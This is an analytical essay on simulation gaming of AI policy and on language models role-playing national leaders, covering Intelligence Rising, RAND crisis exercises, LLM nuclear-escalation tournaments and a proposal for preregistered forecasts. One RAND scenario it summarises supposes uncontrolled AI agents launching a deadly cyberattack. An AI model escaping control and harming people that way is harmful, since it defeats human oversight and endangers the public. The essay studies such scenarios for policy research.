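Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report what the game's three lead facilitators learned from almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

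Players usually raced each other to develop AI. Players running companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in private. Governments reacted slowly. Spying was widespread, and players often stole rivals' AI models or the secrets behind them. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used force to stop it. The MAIM theory of deterrence predicts much the same response, but the threat of force had not prevented the race. Players did reach agreements to slow down, usually after a government had imposed its will on companies, but deception was common even then. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals.

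Players acted in bad faith without being told to model dishonest officials. They had strong incentives to deceive, so a rational-actor model could have predicted much of this behavior.

The game includes a president, but the facilitators found that even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. Such players will probably find it even harder to portray one man's grudges. The facilitators also report that American elections disrupted long-term strategy, while China was generally more consistent and rational. This could be a sound judgement about China, or it could be the error Wright described, of overlooking the domestic pressures on foreign leaders.

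The findings are the facilitators' recollections, which an independent specialist collected in structured interviews, so words such as "often" and "usually" aren't based on published counts. The game is also meant both to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and a game that aims to make people worry about races may produce more races.

### Advising a president who is not in the room

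RAND's Day After AGI exercises put players closer to real decisions. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, presents a crisis, and then makes it worse. At the end, the players recommend a course of action to the president.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a role-play exercise, beginning in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of them were in the same run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control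 were responsible.

At first, nobody knew who was to blame for the attack. The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and might require military moves around Taiwan, while an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China. They could not prepare for both, so they wanted better ways to trace attacks and looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be infected.

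The exercise's scenario is close to Wright's, in which hawks blame a blackout on China. The players recognized the uncertainty and tried to resolve it, much as Wright's critics said officials would. But Wright worried about a president who does not listen to such people, and the exercise stops before the president decides.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about a different crisis. China begins a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already built AGI and asks Washington for help. The players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, but disagreed about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold China back. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some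 of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted faster, more aggressive action, even if it bypassed normal procedures.

So people who had the same briefing and served the same president gave different advice because they held different beliefs about AI. The ideological model and a rational-actor model that allowed for different beliefs would both predict this.

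Rich Girven of RAND presents the series as evidence about "the human side of AGI policy", and it has since grown. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario about an AI-designed virus. But the format leaves out much of the human side that the critics care about. RAND asks for only "light roleplay", in which players represent the interests of their posts and need not imitate anyone who has held them. The design has no role for a Defense secretary who despises a company's chief executive, and nobody plays China's leaders.

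RAND's exercises aim to find out what information, tools and plans a government would want in a crisis, so this isn't a failure by RAND's own standard. RAND could adapt them by adding a president who sometimes rejects the committee's advice, or who takes a call from a friend in the industry before deciding. Roughly this happened with the executive order that Trump called off in May 2026. Comparing the versions would show which recommendations still worked when the president ignored part of them.

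### Language models as leaders

Human players are expensive and get tired, so researchers have begun to use language models in their place. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models now outperform all three.

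In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a nuclear move had a small random chance of being more severe than the one the model chose. The models also received descriptions of the leaders they were playing, who plainly resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. President Alpha was young, cautious and concerned about his image, while Premier Beta was cunning, dramatic and unpredictable.

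Games with the same forces and the same stakes turned out very differently. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, the results were:

| Players | Most extreme move | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against itself | Nuclear alerts and posturing | 40 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against Claude | Use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield | 19 turns |
| Claude against Gemini | Threat of a full nuclear strike | 16 turns |

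Time limits mattered too. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games that had no deadline but won six of the eight that had one, because it became much more willing to escalate when it was about to lose. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

The models' behavior was also unlike anything in the historical record. In 95% of the games, at least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, and no model ever made a concession, however small. Kennedy and Khrushchev both compromised in 1962, so a simulation whose leaders resemble them but never compromise is a poor guide to how such men would behave. Payne agrees that such simulations need to be calibrated against human behavior.

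Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, simulated Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Eight models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and versions of GLM and Kimi, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. Adl and Williams then used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each gave to self-interest, reciprocity, equality, norms and keeping commitments. This is the same idea as estimating an actor's spite from past decisions.

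All eight models escalated more when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. Instructions that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation back almost to its normal level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of the games that Adl and Williams counted as clean, and only three of the eight models managed it. DeepSeek did so most often, by dealing only with Denmark.

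Changing the instructions can alter the result so much that the 1.9% is not an estimate of the chance that this will happen. The game also still treats a government as a single actor, with a language model in place of the usual utility function.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked models to analyze a real conflict instead of role-playing one. They chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, 2026, as the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and wrote 42 questions whose answers they could later check. For each moment, they gave the leading models of the time only the news published by then. The models' training had ended before the war, so they could not have memorized the outcome.

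The models did better on economics and logistics than on political signals and unstable leadership, as critics of rational-actor models would expect. But questions about politics and leadership may be harder for everyone, and people would have to answer the same questions to show whether the weakness is specific to the models. Li and colleagues also chose the turning points in hindsight, which a real forecaster cannot do, and they say the study is not a forecasting benchmark.

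### Differences among models and differences among leaders

Payne concludes that the character of the players mattered more than their material power. This challenges structural realism, the theory that states with similar power in similar positions will behave alike. It also seems to support the critics, who think analysts should study a country's leader as well as its interests.

One obvious objection has no good answer in the tournament results: GPT-5.2 and Claude differ because two companies trained them differently, which is no evidence about how Xi differs from Trump. The games show that capable players can make different choices in the same strategic position, but expected utility theory already allows for this. How much human leaders differ is a separate question, since long political careers and shared advisers might make them more alike than three language models, while personalist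 rule might make them less alike. A thousand more games would not help, because the sample would still contain only three players.

Each model kept its own style whether it played the cautious president or the erratic premier. Payne reasonably offers this as evidence that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results. But it also suggests that the description of the leader had less influence than the choice of model. That would be a problem for anyone trying to simulate a particular leader, since an analyst who told Claude to play Trump might learn mostly about Claude's own style.

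Even a single model can behave differently in different languages. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which they could destroy an opponent that had no way to retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. A model simulating Xi might therefore behave differently in Chinese than in English, for reasons unrelated to Xi.

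In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 nuclear scenarios. They asked every question five times, changing only the order of the answer choices. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed 43% of the time. Even a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). Still, a researcher who ran a simulation once could easily mistake an unusual answer for a prediction.

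Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. These choices may reflect an accurate picture of North Korea or a stereotype. The benchmark has no right answers, so it cannot be used to tell which.

### Predictions registered in advance

Comparison with real decisions would settle more of this. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave models descriptions of the parliament's members and asked how each would vote. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), the simulation scored 0.793 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. This is encouraging, but members mostly follow their national parties, so a simulation could score well by predicting the party line without capturing anyone's character.

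Researchers who simulate ordinary people can check their results against surveys, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists studies that did so by comparing averages and correlations. No such survey exists for presidents, and past decisions are not a good substitute because a model's training data may include accounts of them. Li and colleagues cite evidence that telling a model to pretend it does not know the outcome does not reliably solve this problem.

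The better test is to publish predictions before the decision. For example, researchers could choose an AI order that a president is due to sign on a certain date and do the following:

1. Fix the model, the language, the instructions, the number of runs and the exact question.
2. Run one version that describes the president's character and past conduct, and another that describes only the country's interests.
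3. Publish both results before the date, together with the market's price and the base rate for similar orders.
4. Score all of them afterwards.

Suppose the simulated president signs in 30 of 100 runs with the description of his character and in 80 of 100 without it. If the real president does not sign, the Brier scores are 0.09 with the description and 0.64 without it, so the description has improved the forecast. If he signs, the scores are 0.49 and 0.04, and the description has made the forecast worse. Over many decisions, the difference in scores would measure how much knowing the leader adds to knowing the interests, which is what the critics and their opponents disagree about.

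A few successes would not be enough, because with 20 decisions, chance alone typically moves a 50% success rate up or down by about 11 percentage points. An improvement of 10 points could therefore easily be due to chance, but a difference as large as the one Green found, 62% against 31%, would probably be visible.

Human role-players could take the same test. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, with most of that going to writing the description. At that rate, testing twenty decisions would cost about as much as 1,000 hours of an expert's time, or half a year's work for one person.
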